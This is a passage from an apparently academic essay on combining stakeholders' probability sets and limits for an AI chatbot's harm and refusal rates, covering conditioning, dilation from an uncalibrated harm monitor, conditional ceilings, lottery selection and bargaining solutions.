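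To prevent this, they require that whenever one distribution is chosen from each person's set, the group must keep at least one weighted average of the chosen distributions. If Ann's set includes 60% and Bob's includes 30%, the group must keep some probability between 30% and 60%. A developer could use this condition when combining experts' beliefs into a world model, since it stops anyone from quietly dropping the pessimists' beliefs.

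Sharing a belief set may not be enough, however. Suppose Ann and Bob both think that the event has a probability of 20% to 80%, and that Bob now gets from the reform if the event happens what Ann gets if it doesn't, and vice versa. Neither can conclude that doing nothing is at least as good as the reform, because Ann expects to gain 10 if the probability is 80%, and Bob expects the same if it is 20%. But they are relying on different parts of the same set, and their average result is a loss of 20 whether or not the event happens, so the group can conclude that doing nothing is at least as good.

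Kurata and Nakamura prove that if each person has some preference about which all the others are indifferent, a group that follows such shared reservations must either ignore the values of everyone except one person or count only people who all have the same single distribution.

This makes the burden of proof important for a verifier. Suppose the shared world model puts the probability that the filter is strict anywhere from 10% to 90%, and a system passes unless some stakeholder can prove a violation. The new filter then passes, because the regulator can't rule out 90%, where the harm rate would be acceptable, and the customer can't rule out 10%, where the refusal rate would be acceptable. Their apparent agreement is spurious, since no probability in the range satisfies both.

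If the developer instead has to show that every distribution in the belief set is acceptable to every stakeholder, the filter fails. When a system passes this stricter test, all of its possible distributions lie in the intersection of the acceptable sets, so the stakeholders can't have relied on different predictions.

Mongin argues that unanimity can be spurious even when people agree on the probabilities, or when there is no uncertainty at all. For acceptable sets, this can happen if an outcome is defined too broadly. A hospital might tolerate a 20% refusal rate for medical questions because it believes patients who get no answer will see a doctor. An insurer might tolerate the same rate because it believes they won't, which saves it money. Their aims and beliefs are opposed, but they submit the same set, and the disagreement stays hidden because the world model doesn't include what patients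 do after a refusal. Splitting "refused" into "refused and saw a doctor" and "refused and did not" would add the disputed prediction to the model, and the hospital and the insurer would then submit different sets.

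## What happens when new information arrives

The regulator and the customer set their limits before anyone uses the chatbot. Once it is running, a monitor may raise an alarm, or a user may turn out to be a child. The developer should then revise its estimate of the risk, and a limit that was strict enough on average may be far too loose for that user.

### Conditioning a set

To condition a distribution on an event *E*, one discards the outcomes in which *E* didn't happen and rescales the others so that they add up to one. To condition a credal set *A*, one does this to every member and keeps all the results:

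*A* | *E* = { *p*(· | *E*) : *p* in *A*, *p*(*E*) > 0 }.

Distributions in the set that gave *E* a probability of zero drop out, because they have nothing to rescale. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, treat this as the standard rule and call it generalised conditioning. Kyburg and Pittarelli note that it turns a convex set into another convex set, and that linear programming can handle the calculation if the set has straight sides. If every corner gives *E* a positive probability, conditioning the corners is enough to determine the new set.

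Suppose that, under the world model, the chatbot's harm rate is between 0.5% and 1.5% and its refusal rate is between 6% and 12%. Once a user gets an answer rather than a refusal, the probability that it is harmful is between 0.005/0.94 and 0.015/0.88, or about 0.53% to 1.7%. This range is higher and slightly wider than the original because harmful replies make up a larger share of answers than of all replies.

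### A monitor without a manual

Some reports widen the range whichever result they give. Suppose a monitor correctly marks every reply as harmful or harmless using a 1 or a 0, but nobody knows which digit means "harmful". Two engineers agree that 10% of replies are harmful, and that whether a reply is harmful is independent of which digit means "harmful". The first thinks it 10% likely that 1 means "harmful", and the second thinks it 90% likely.

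A reply then gets a 1. The second engineer assigns a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the reply being harmful and 1 meaning harmful, and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the reply being harmless and 1 meaning harmless. The two cases are equally likely, so the second engineer now puts the probability of harm at 50%. For the first engineer, the same two probabilities are 0.01 and 0.81, so the probability of harm is 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%.

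| | Probability that 1 means harmful | Harm before the report | Harm after a 1 | Harm after a 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First engineer | 10% | 10% | 1.2% | 50% |
| Second engineer | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Convex hull of both | 10–90% | 10% | 1.2–50% | 1.2–50% |

The pooled probability of harm is exactly 10% until the monitor reports, and then ranges from about 1% to 50% whichever digit appears. This is called *dilation*, which means that for every possible report, the lower probability of an event falls and its upper probability rises. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) describes it as a uniform loss of precision. *Demystifying Dilation* (Pedersen and Wheeler) credits the same two statisticians with the first systematic study, in 1993.

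Here the dilation wouldn't last long, because harmless replies are much more common than harmful ones. If nine of the first ten replies get a 0 and one gets a 1, that record is about 43 million times as likely if 1 means harmful as if 0 does. Even the first engineer would then be practically certain that 1 means harmful.

But if the pooled set had contained every probability from 0 to 100% that 1 means harmful, no number of replies would narrow it. Conditioning can't move a probability of exactly 0 or 100%, and the probabilities in between still fill the whole range afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* calls this belief inertia. It is a practical reason not to use the hull when some stakeholders hold extreme opinions. Walley answered that evidence can still narrow a set that is close to complete ignorance, as it does here with the range from 10%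 to 90%.

### Whether dilation is a defect

The philosopher Roger White takes dilation as evidence against imprecise probability. In his puzzle, someone writes a statement you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You can't see which side is heads. The coin lands with the statement facing up, and your probability of heads dilates from 50% to the whole range from 0% to 100%. White finds this strange because you seem to have learned nothing about whether the coin landed heads.

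He also appeals to the principle of reflection, under which your present opinion should match the one you expect to have later. If the engineers know that their pooled range will be 1.2% to 50% whatever the monitor reports, it seems they should adopt that range now.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that each member of the set satisfies reflection. The first engineer expects a 1 with probability 82% and a 0 with probability 18%, and the average of 1.2% and 50% with those weights is 10%. Both reports produce the same range but different sets, because the first engineer holds the low figure after a 1 and the second holds it after a 0. A group's range can therefore dilate without any member being unreasonable. This reply is convincing for pooled opinions, because the engineers disagree about what the digit means, and the report makes that disagreement affect their probabilities.

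Pedersen and Wheeler add that dilation can occur only if the event and the report are dependent under at least one member of the set. If harm and the report are independent under every member, no member's probability changes, so the range doesn't either. The engineers' example can look mysterious because harm is independent of the digit's *meaning*, but harm is independent of the digit itself only for someone who thinks the two meanings equally likely. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, later found exceptions to Pedersen and Wheeler's general account of when dilation occurs, but the need for dependence doesn't rely on that account.

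Pedersen and Wheeler distinguish proper dilation from improper dilation, which happens when a model leaves out something the group knows. In their clearest example of proper dilation, somebody tosses a fair coin twice and makes the second result depend on the first in some unknown way. Learning the second result should leave you with no idea about the first, because the two may always match or always differ.

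For puzzles like White's, they argue that one may consistently keep the probability of heads at 50%. They support this with a betting game in which a player hears that a fair coin landed the same way as a second coin of unknown bias, then guesses how the fair coin landed. A player who ignores the announcement and guesses at random loses nothing on average, whatever the second coin's bias.

That defence works less well for a safety monitor. A developer who ignores the digits still has a 10% harm rate, so the monitor has not made the risk worse. But if 1 means harmful, every reply with a 1 does harm, and the 10% average does not protect the people who receive those replies.

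Another possible way to avoid dilation is to change the updating rule. Bradley and Steele examine this option, along with excluding sets that can dilate, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*. In their later paper they conclude that dilation is not a good reason to abandon generalised conditioning. The obvious alternatives can be worse. Suppose the group keeps only the members that gave the report the highest probability. That leaves the first engineer after a 1 and the second after a 0, so the probability of harm falls to 1.2% either way. The group would know in advance that any report would make the chatbot look safer. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, show that two other updating rules can contradict each other about whether a range widens or narrows.

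### Paying to avoid information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person with a single probability distribution never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before a decision, because they can always ignore the evidence and choose as before, and can sometimes use it to choose better.

Bradley and Steele show that someone who uses a set of probabilities may pay to avoid information. In their example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. You may take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before you learn which urn the coin selected, the probability of black is 50%, so the bet is worth 1 on average. Once you learn it, the probability of black widens to a range from 0 to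 100%, and the bet's expected value ranges from −1 to 3. Someone who judges each option by its worst expected value would then refuse the bet and get nothing, so they would pay any amount below 1 not to learn which urn was selected.

They also describe the case as a committee's decision. Mrs. Black thinks that all the black marbles are in the first urn, and Mr. White thinks that they are all in the second. If either decided alone, learning which urn it is would be worth 1.5, because that person would bet only on the right urn. But both know that the committee will refuse the bet whichever urn is reported, so they agree to pay not to find out.

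Bradley and Steele recommend a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if every distribution in the set favours some alternative. They prove that looking at free evidence is always permissible under this rule. Paying to avoid it is sometimes permissible but never required. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs does better.

A verifier can't easily follow this advice. Suppose a clinic delivers a reply only if its probability of harm is at most 20% under every opinion in the belief set. Every reply passes at 10% without the monitor but fails with it, because the upper probability is 50% after either digit. This gives the developer a reason to unplug the monitor. A more permissive clinic could deliver any reply that at least one engineer considers safe enough, but then disagreement among the engineers would help the developer get replies approved.

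A better solution is for the clinic to approve a plan before the monitor reports. One plan is to deliver everything regardless of the digit, which has a harm rate of 10%, the same as without the monitor. Since the clinic can always choose a plan that ignores the monitor, installing the monitor can't make the best plan worse. But this works only if the requirement applies to the overall harm rate, and such a requirement places few limits on individual cases.

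### Requirements after a signal

The regulator caps the overall probability of harm at 2%. If a signal appears with probability *s*, the probability that both the signal and harm occur is at most 2%, so the probability of harm *given* the signal can be as high as 0.02/*s*.

| How often the signal appears | Highest permitted harm rate after it |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 4% | 50% |
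| 2% or less | 100% |

Suppose 2% of users mention that they are children. A chatbot that harms all of them and nobody else exactly meets the regulator's 2% limit. If nobody has fixed how often this signal appears, conditioning the regulator's set on it gives no limit on harm to these users, since the set includes distributions in which the signal is rare and always comes with harm.

Conditioning on new information gives the risks that are compatible with the overall limit, and these may be very different from the risks a regulator would accept after learning it. For example, a regulator who accepts an average 2% risk of harm hasn't agreed that a child can face a 100% risk.

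A specification that software checks while the system is running therefore needs *conditional ceilings*. To cap harm at *t* after a signal, one requires

P(harm and signal) ≤ *t* × P(signal).

A limit on the harm rate after a given signal is linear, like other limits on proportions, provided that the outcomes record the signal as well as the reply. It can therefore be added to the list of inequalities when the stakeholders' sets are intersected. The overall harm rate is the average of the rates after each signal, weighted by how often each signal appears. For example, if children make up 2% of users, ceilings of 5% for children and 1.9% for everyone else guarantee an overall rate below 2%. A ceiling of 2% after every signal guarantees an overall rate of at most 2%, however often each signal appears.

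If a signal were detailed enough to identify each harmful reply, a 2% ceiling after every signal would ban harm altogether, so it makes sense to use only signals that the system can observe before it replies. Rare signals also take more conversations to test. To support a 2% ceiling with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 150 cases without harm. If the signal appears in 2% of conversations, finding that many cases takes about 7,500 conversations. Testers who can produce the signal themselves, for example by posing as children, need only the 150.

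### Pooling before or after the news

With the hull rule, pooling and then conditioning gives the same set as conditioning and then pooling, so the engineers get 1.2% to 50% in either order. This assumes that they agree on the *likelihood* of the evidence, meaning how probable it is under each outcome. Stewart and Ojea Quintana point out that the order might matter if they don't.

If the only outcomes are "harmful" and "harmless", the engineers disagree about the likelihoods. The first thinks a harmful reply has a 10% chance of getting a 1, and the second thinks it has a 90% chance. A group that recorded only their shared 10% probability of harm couldn't use the monitor. If the outcomes also include what the digits mean, the engineers agree on every likelihood, because the outcome then determines the digit. A group should therefore pool opinions in enough detail that its members agree on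 how to read the evidence.

The order of intersecting and conditioning matters even when everyone interprets the evidence the same way. If a distribution belongs to every set, its conditioned version belongs to every conditioned set, so intersecting first never gives a larger set than conditioning first. It can give a smaller one. For example, the regulator's and the customer's limits cap harm among answered requests at about 2.2% only if the group intersects them before conditioning.

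Intersecting the stakeholders' sets before updating on new information can also produce an empty set. Suppose one engineer thinks an alarm sounds in 1% of conversations, another thinks 5%, and both think half of all alarms are genuine. Their belief sets have no distribution in common. Once an alarm has sounded, how often alarms occur no longer matters, and both engineers put the probability that it is genuine at 50%.

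In these examples, the better order depends on whether the sets express requirements or beliefs. With requirements, the group should intersect first, because conditioning first discards a limit that follows from what the stakeholders asked for. With beliefs, the group should condition first, because intersecting first treats a disagreement about the past frequency of alarms as if it still mattered.

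### Testing the monitor or asking again

The easiest remedy for the missing manual is to show the monitor a reply that everyone considers harmful and see which digit appears. This one test establishes how the report depends on harm, which removes the dilation. Real monitors make mistakes, but measuring their error rates serves the same purpose. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful replies and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones, and the harm rate is between 0.5% and 1.5%. After an alarm, the probability of harm is between about 8% and 22%. Without one, it is between about 0.05% and 0.16%. The range widens after an alarm and narrows without one, so the monitor is informative and nobody has a reason to avoid it.

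A group could also assume that the report is irrelevant, which Pedersen and Wheeler show is consistent in some cases. That removes the dilation without any testing, but for a safety monitor it also removes the warning. They say that proper dilation is a warning of a possible interaction, and a developer who sees it knows which measurement to make next. However, measuring the monitor improves only the belief set. It doesn't lower the harm rate that an overall limit permits after an alarm, so the group still needs conditional ceilings.

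Pooling again after each report takes more work and helps in fewer cases. If members share all their evidence and agree on its likelihood, pooling again with the hull gives the same set that the developer could have computed by conditioning. A new round is useful if some members have evidence of their own or have changed their minds about the monitor. It can also help with requirements that nobody foresaw, since a regulator who hears about the children will probably name a limit far below 100%.

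But new information can undo a fair agreement. Suppose two clinics each accept a harm rate of up to 1%. They agree to a trial in which a random draw gives one clinic a version with a 1.5% harm rate and the other a version with a 0.1% rate. Before the draw, each clinic expects a rate of 0.8%. Afterward, the losing clinic faces 1.5%, and if the group pools again by intersection, that clinic can veto the trial. Clinics that want such trials should agree beforehand that the draw won't reopen the specification. If they want a limit of 1% whatever the draw, they should write it as a conditional ceiling, which will prevent this trial from starting.

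## Choosing a deployment when no distribution satisfies everyone

No mixture of the cautious chatbot (0.1% harm, 15% refusals) and the permissive one (0.9% harm, 3% refusals) satisfies everyone. A mixture that is 55% cautious would meet the safety team's 0.5% cap on harm and the customer's 10% cap on refusals. But the regulator's 0.3% cap on harm requires a mixture that is at least 75% cautious, and the customer's cap allows at most 58%.

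Delaying the decision keeps the current system running. If that is the permissive version, another month's delay means another month of harm at three times the regulator's cap. Teh and Goldberg, who devised this example, therefore count the current system among the options. They have published two methods for choosing. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (October 2026) looks for the mixture that the fewest stakeholders reject, and *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (November 2026) looks for the one that breaks the limits least severely.

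### Counting rejections

| Share of the cautious version | Who rejects the mixture |
| --- | --- |
| Below 50% | Safety team, regulator |
| 50–58% | Regulator |
| Between 58% and 75% | Regulator, customer |
| 75–100% | Customer |

The smallest possible number of rejections is one, so the developer may choose any share in the second or fourth row. This rules out a compromise such as 67%, which slightly breaks both the regulator's limit and the customer's. That seems right for legal limits, since a company that slightly exceeds a legal cap has still broken the law.

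However, the count doesn't show whether to disappoint the regulator or the customer, or how badly the developer would disappoint them. Using only the cautious version gives a refusal rate of 15%, and giving it a 75% share gives 12%. The customer rejects both, so they count the same, although the 75% share is better for the customer and within everyone else's limits.

With many versions and stakeholders, even finding the minimum number of rejections can be hard. Suppose four teams each want at least 25% of traffic for their own version, and a fifth version is available as a spare. For each of the six pairs of teams, 16 customers insist that the pair's two versions together get at most 25%. Satisfying two teams would make at least 16 customers reject the lottery, so the best lottery satisfies only one. It gives that team's version 25% and the spare 75%, and the other three teams reject it.

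If only some pairs of teams had such customers, we could draw each team as a dot and connect those pairs with lines. Every line would then need a disappointed team on at least one end. Finding the smallest set of dots that includes an end of every line is called the minimum vertex cover problem. It is hard even to approximate when every dot has exactly three lines, and Teh and Goldberg show that any method for minimizing rejections would solve it equally well. Minimizing rejections is therefore *APX-hard*. Unless P = NP, there is some percentage above the minimum that no efficient algorithm can always stay within, even if the developer knows every stakeholder's requirements exactly.

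This matters less for a developer with only a few versions. With *m* versions, some optimal lottery meets *m* − 1 conditions, each of which either gives a version no traffic or puts a stakeholder exactly at the threshold. A program can find such a lottery by trying every combination of *m* − 1 conditions. With three versions and 1,000 stakeholders there are 502,503 combinations, which a laptop can check, but with ten versions there are about 3 × 10²¹.

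A faster method works if the developer is willing to disappoint only a few stakeholders. It finds a conflicting group of at most *m* stakeholders, tries dropping each of them in turn, and repeats with those who remain. With ten versions and at most two stakeholders dropped, this takes at most 100 branches. A third method works for long menus if some optimal lottery leaves everyone who accepts it a comfortable margin, because an equally good lottery then uses relatively few versions. For 1,000 stakeholders with margins of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, 169 versions are enough, however many the menu contains.

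### Asking a sample of stakeholders

A company with a million customers can't question all of them. Teh and Goldberg propose drawing a random sample, learning the sampled stakeholders' requirements from yes-or-no questions, and minimizing the number of rejections within the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting lottery has at most

8*n* √((*m* log(2*ek*/*m*) + log(8/δ)) / *k*)

more rejections than the best one, where *k* is the sample size and *n* the number of stakeholders. As a proportion of *n*, this error doesn't depend on *n*, so a company with a million customers needs no larger a sample than one with a thousand.

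The guarantee is very conservative. With three versions, the formula requires a sample of about 285,000 to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the error is at most ten percentage points. Simulations suggest that much smaller samples can work. Teh and Goldberg generated 40 populations of 500 stakeholders choosing among three versions, so that 85% of each population accepted one particular lottery. With a sample of 120, an average of seven or eight more stakeholders rejected the resulting lottery than the minimum of about 75. With a sample of 30, more than 30 additional stakeholders rejected it.

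They also tested a linear program that penalizes a lottery if stakeholders reject it or accept it only narrowly. It is fast for any number of versions, but its accuracy depended heavily on how close the stakeholders were to their thresholds. When those who accepted the planted lottery did so by a clear margin, one setting of the program reduced the average excess from 1.7% of the population to 0.5%. When they accepted it only narrowly, the same setting raised the excess from 1.4% to 9.2%.

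A fixed panel offers much less protection than a random sample. Suppose a developer always consults the same 100 of its 1,000 customers, and they accept any mixture of versions A and B but reject any use of version C. If the developer deploys A and the other 900 customers accept only B, all 900 will reject a deployment when B would have satisfied everyone. Asking the panel more questions wouldn't have revealed this. In general, for three or more versions, any deterministic method that questions only *K* of the *n* stakeholders can cause *n* − *K* unnecessary rejections. A real panel's answers usually give the developer some information about the other customers, but this isn't guaranteed if the developer chose the panel for convenience.

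Random sampling can miss small groups with special needs. If 0.5% of users need a stricter limit, a random sample of 120 has about a 55% chance of including none of them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests drawing on methods for selecting representative citizens' assemblies, or sampling separately from different parts of the population. It adds that people whose preferences are hard to elicit, such as small children, may need somebody to represent them. A developer who already knows which groups face the greatest danger should include them deliberately instead of relying on chance.

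### Measuring how badly a limit is broken

A stakeholder's acceptable set doesn't determine the scale of their scores, so the amount by which a mixture misses a threshold isn't a well-defined measure of severity.

*Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* removes this arbitrariness by *normalizing* the scores. From a stakeholder's score for each version, one subtracts the average of that stakeholder's scores, which gives a list of numbers *w* that add up to zero. The violation of a mixture *x* is then

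*v*(*x*) = max(0, threshold − average score of *x*) / ‖*w*‖,

where ‖*w*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of *w*. Multiplying all the scores and the threshold by ten, or adding five to them, leaves *v* unchanged. Geometrically, *v* is the distance from a rejected mixture to the flat boundary of the stakeholder's acceptable set.

The rule then minimizes a *power mean* of these distances,

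((*v*₁^*p* + … + *v*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*),

where *p* is at least 1. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* grows, the largest violation counts for more, and in the limit only the largest one matters.

With two versions, each distance is proportional to how many percentage points the cautious share is from what the stakeholder wants. For the original three stakeholders, *p* = 1 allows any share from 58% to 75%, because moving the mixture closer to the regulator's limit moves it away from the customer's by the same amount. Any larger *p* gives the midpoint, 67%. The effect of *p* is easier to see if three customers, instead of one, cap refusals at 10%.

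| *p* | Share of the cautious version | Harm rate | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 58.3% | 0.43% | 10% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 0.40% | 10.5% |
| Unlimited | 66.7% | 0.37% | 11% |

The three customers completely outweigh the regulator when *p* = 1, but their number makes no difference when *p* is unlimited. In a simulation by Teh and Goldberg with 300 stakeholders and six versions, moving from *p* = 1 to unlimited *p* reduced the largest violation from 0.391 to 0.225 and raised the average from 0.047 to 0.066. A group that uses this rule should choose *p* before it sees the results, since the choice partly determines who wins.

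Once the boundaries are known, the calculation is easy because the power mean is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Learning the boundaries takes on the order of *nm* log(1/ε) questions, where ε is the precision of the scores, and no deterministic method that finds every boundary can use substantially fewer. Yes-or-no answers determine a stakeholder's distances if the stakeholder accepts some version by a margin or rejects exactly one version.

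In the remaining cases, every version that the stakeholder accepts only just reaches the threshold, and the stakeholder rejects at least two others. A regulator who tolerates no harm is an example. If one version is harmless and two are not, the regulator accepts only the harmless one and rejects every mixture that includes either of the others, so the developer can't tell from the answers which of the two is worse. This is a serious gap for safety, but the developer can close it by asking for the versions' measured harm rates.

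If the developer has only yes-or-no answers, Teh and Goldberg recommend assuming the largest violation consistent with them, which equals the distance to the acceptable set. If a fraction *b* of the stakeholders give only yes-or-no answers, the resulting power mean exceeds the best possible one by at most √2 × *b*^(1/*p*). For *b* = 1%, this bound is about 0.014 when *p* = 1 and 0.14 when *p* = 2. No method relying on such answers can improve the worst case by more than a factor of about 24.

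Sampling also works for this rule, but emphasizing the largest violations means asking many more questions. The number of questions that guarantees a given error grows as that error to the power −2*p*, so halving the error takes four times as many questions when *p* = 1 and 16 times as many when *p* = 2. Teh and Goldberg also simulated asking a total of 3,200 questions in a population of 1,000 stakeholders in five conflicting groups, with ten versions and *p* = 2. Asking 80 people 40 questions each gave an average excess of 0.006, compared with 0.037 for asking 320 people ten questions each and 0.038 for learning five people's boundaries exactly. The best split depended on the population. When the thresholds lay nearer the middle of people's scores, the survey of 320 did about as well as the survey of 80.

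### Why a small distance can hide a large harm

The distance and counting rules can disagree sharply. Suppose 1,000 customers cap refusals at 10% and one regulator caps harm at 0.3%. With unlimited *p*, the distance rule picks a 67% share, which all 1,001 stakeholders reject. The counting rule allows any share up to 58%, which only the regulator rejects. Teh and Goldberg warn that a small total distance can hide small shortfalls for many people. But counting favours the customers here even if the regulator acts for millions of people who have no vote.

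Distance also measures changes in traffic rather than changes in harm. Suppose the permissive version did harm ten times as often, at 9%, and the regulator's cap were about 2.3%, so that the regulator still needed a 75% share. The distances would stay the same and the rule would again choose 67%, but the harm rate would exceed the cap by 0.74 percentage points instead of 0.07.

Worse, the answer can depend on versions nobody would deploy. Suppose the developer adds a faulty version to the menu. It does harm on 10% of risky prompts and refuses 3% of harmless requests. This version is never better than the permissive one, so no sensible mixture includes it. But it greatly widens the spread of the regulator's scores, which shrinks all of the regulator's normalized violations. With *p* = 2 and one customer, the chosen share falls from 67% to about 58.5%, close to the customer's limit.

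This happens because the rule measures distance to a boundary that extends beyond the simplex. The nearest point on the regulator's boundary now gives the faulty version a negative share of traffic, which is impossible. Measuring distance to the acceptable set itself would largely solve the problem here, giving a share of about 68%. A developer who uses the original rule should at least remove such versions first, and someone else should check the menu.

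If everyone's limits concern measurable rates, the group could avoid these difficulties by agreeing on how bad each excess is. For example, it might decide that a tenth of a percentage point of excess harm is as bad as five percentage points of excess refusals. That is a moral judgement, and stakeholders may refuse to make it together. With the distance rule, they don't have to make it explicitly, but the geometry of the menu then determines how the excesses are weighed against each other.

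### Bargaining from a fallback

Bargaining theory offers another way to compare stakeholders, based on how much each gains over what they would get without an agreement. The outcome without an agreement is called the *disagreement point*, or fallback. ARIA had this approach in mind when it asked researchers for "quantitative bargaining solutions". Bargaining makes sense only if some available outcome is at least as good as the fallback for everyone, and *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of the problem.

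Two solutions are standard. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) introduced the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) introduced the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had.

To apply the two solutions to the chatbot, suppose an old version with 0.9% harm and 15% refusals stays in use if talks fail. Let each stakeholder's *margin* be its limit minus the actual rate. If λ is the cautious share, the regulator's margin improves by 0.8λ percentage points and the customer's by 12(1 − λ). The product of these gains is largest at λ = 50%, where each stakeholder also gets half of its largest possible gain, so the two solutions agree. But the limits don't affect this result, because each gain is the difference between two margins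 and the limit cancels out. The harm rate is 0.5%, well above the regulator's cap, while the refusal rate is 9%, below the customer's limit.

To make the limits matter, the group can stop counting improvements once a limit is met. The regulator can then gain at most 0.6 points, which takes harm from 0.9% to 0.3%, and the customer at most 5 points, which takes refusals from 15% to 10%. The Nash solution becomes 58%, exactly the customer's limit, with a harm rate of 0.43%. Beyond that share, each further point would reduce the customer's gain by a larger proportion than it would increase the regulator's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution solves

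0.8λ / 0.6 = 12(1 − λ) / 5,

which gives a share of about 64%, a harm rate of 0.39% and a refusal rate of 10.7%. Each side gets six-sevenths of what it could have had. The safety team doesn't affect either answer, since any share of at least 50% meets its limit.

The solutions differ because they rest on different axioms. In *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, Rachmilevitch compares solutions that leave no option that would be better for everyone, treat the parties alike and don't depend on the units of measurement. Nash's is the only one of these that satisfies *independence*, meaning that removing options nobody chose doesn't change the result. Only Kalai and Smorodinsky's is *monotonic*, which roughly means that a party doesn't lose when the available options improve in its favour.

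Independence is valuable when the developer controls which options are available. If the developer announced that it couldn't send more than 70% of conversations to the cautious version, the Nash solution would still be 58%, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would fall from 64% to about 63%, because the regulator's best possible gain would be smaller. Monotonicity, on the other hand, removes a regulator's reason to oppose an engineering improvement that might otherwise leave it worse off.

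The solutions also treat duplicate stakeholders differently. If a second regulator joins with the same 0.3% cap, the Nash product counts the gain from lower harm twice and the share rises from 58% to 67%, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky share stays at 64%. With more than two parties, giving everyone the same fraction can leave possible improvements unused. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) modifies the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to make it always efficient.

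### Who benefits from the fallback

The disagreement point can matter more than the choice of solution.

| If talks fail | Harm | Refusals | Nash share | Kalai–Smorodinsky share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The old version stays | 0.9% | 15% | 58% | 64% |
| A safer old version stays | 0.6% | 15% | 69% | 67% |
| The permissive version runs | 0.9% | 3% | 58% | 58% |
| The service closes | 0% | 100% | 75% | 75% |

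In the last two rows, one side already has everything it asked for and will accept nothing worse. A regulator that can close the service therefore gets its full 0.3%. If the developer has already launched the permissive version and the regulator can't stop it, the customer has the advantage. This rewards a developer for launching before negotiating.

Lahiri (1988), in *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and A New Solution*, considers it intuitive that a party with a better fallback should get more. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations where the parties can make threats. This theory is reasonable as a prediction of what powerful parties will agree to, but much less attractive as a safety standard. A patient who depends on the chatbot has a poor fallback, and that is no reason to expose the patient to more risk. A group that wants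 to bargain fairly should choose a fallback that none of the parties can manipulate, such as the rates of a service that the public already accepts.

Both solutions at least avoid comparing the parties' scales. If the regulator measured harm per million replies, its gains would be 10,000 times as large, but neither answer would change. The *egalitarian* solution, which maximizes the smallest gain, does require a comparison. If a percentage point of harm counts the same as a point of refusals, the regulator's gain is always the smaller one, and the solution is a 75% share. If a point of harm counts ten times as much, the share falls to 60%. Giving harm more weight leads to more harm, because a small reduction then counts as a large gain for the regulator. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) shows that egalitarian solutions are the only monotonic ones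 under some weak further axioms, so a solution that avoids interpersonal comparisons must give up either monotonicity or one of those axioms.

Changing the units of utility doesn't affect the result, but changing attitudes to risk does. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which two people divide a pie and get nothing if they disagree. The first values a share at its size and the second at its square root, so the second is more averse to risk. The first person gets about 67% under the Nash solution and 62% under Kalai–Smorodinsky, whereas two people with the same attitude to risk would get half each. In a negotiation over safety, the more cautious side would tend to get less because of its caution. The same paper describes the decision between the two solutions as "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser", so better software won't help a group make it.

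### Limits that nobody may trade

Every rule so far allows a mixture to exceed a safety limit in return for fewer refusals. Teh and Goldberg conclude that minimizing total violation cannot replace requirements that must hold without exception, and that the developer should impose these requirements as constraints before comparing mixtures. If the regulator's 0.3% is such a requirement, only shares of at least 75% remain. The distance rule and both bargaining solutions then all give 75%, and the customer gets a refusal rate of 12%.

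A hard limit on harmful replies can't be traded against refusals, so it may require many more refusals to prevent a few harmful replies. Suppose 1% of a million requests are risky. Raising the share from 67% to 75% prevents about seven harmful replies and causes about 9,900 more refusals. If the harmful replies are instructions for making a weapon, the extra refusals are clearly justified. If the replies are only rude, the extra refusals probably aren't justified, and for a medical chatbot some refusals may do harm. A hard limit is therefore easiest to defend when the outcome it limits includes only severe harms.

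If every stakeholder can declare a limit non-negotiable, the group is back to requiring everyone's approval. A reasonable test is whether the stakeholder would rather close the service than exceed the limit. A customer who would keep using the chatbot with 12% refusals has expressed a strong preference, but not a hard limit. A regulator might prefer closing the service to accepting a harm rate of 0.4%. Stakeholders can lie about this, as they can about any limit.

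When the hard limits alone rule out every option, the group shouldn't look for a compromise among them. Choo and colleagues would send the developer back to change the options, and the right change may be to leave AI out. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), the first collective decision about any system is whether anyone should build and deploy it at all. The paper cites the view that the best solution to a problem "may not involve technology". Meanwhile, the existing service must also meet the hard limits. Otherwise, rejecting every new version would leave users with an old one that may be worse.

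New options may also be easier to find than they seem. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt for a language model to simulate a negotiation among everyone involved in a situation. Before the negotiation starts, the model must list possible actions, including creative ones that the description of the situation doesn't mention.

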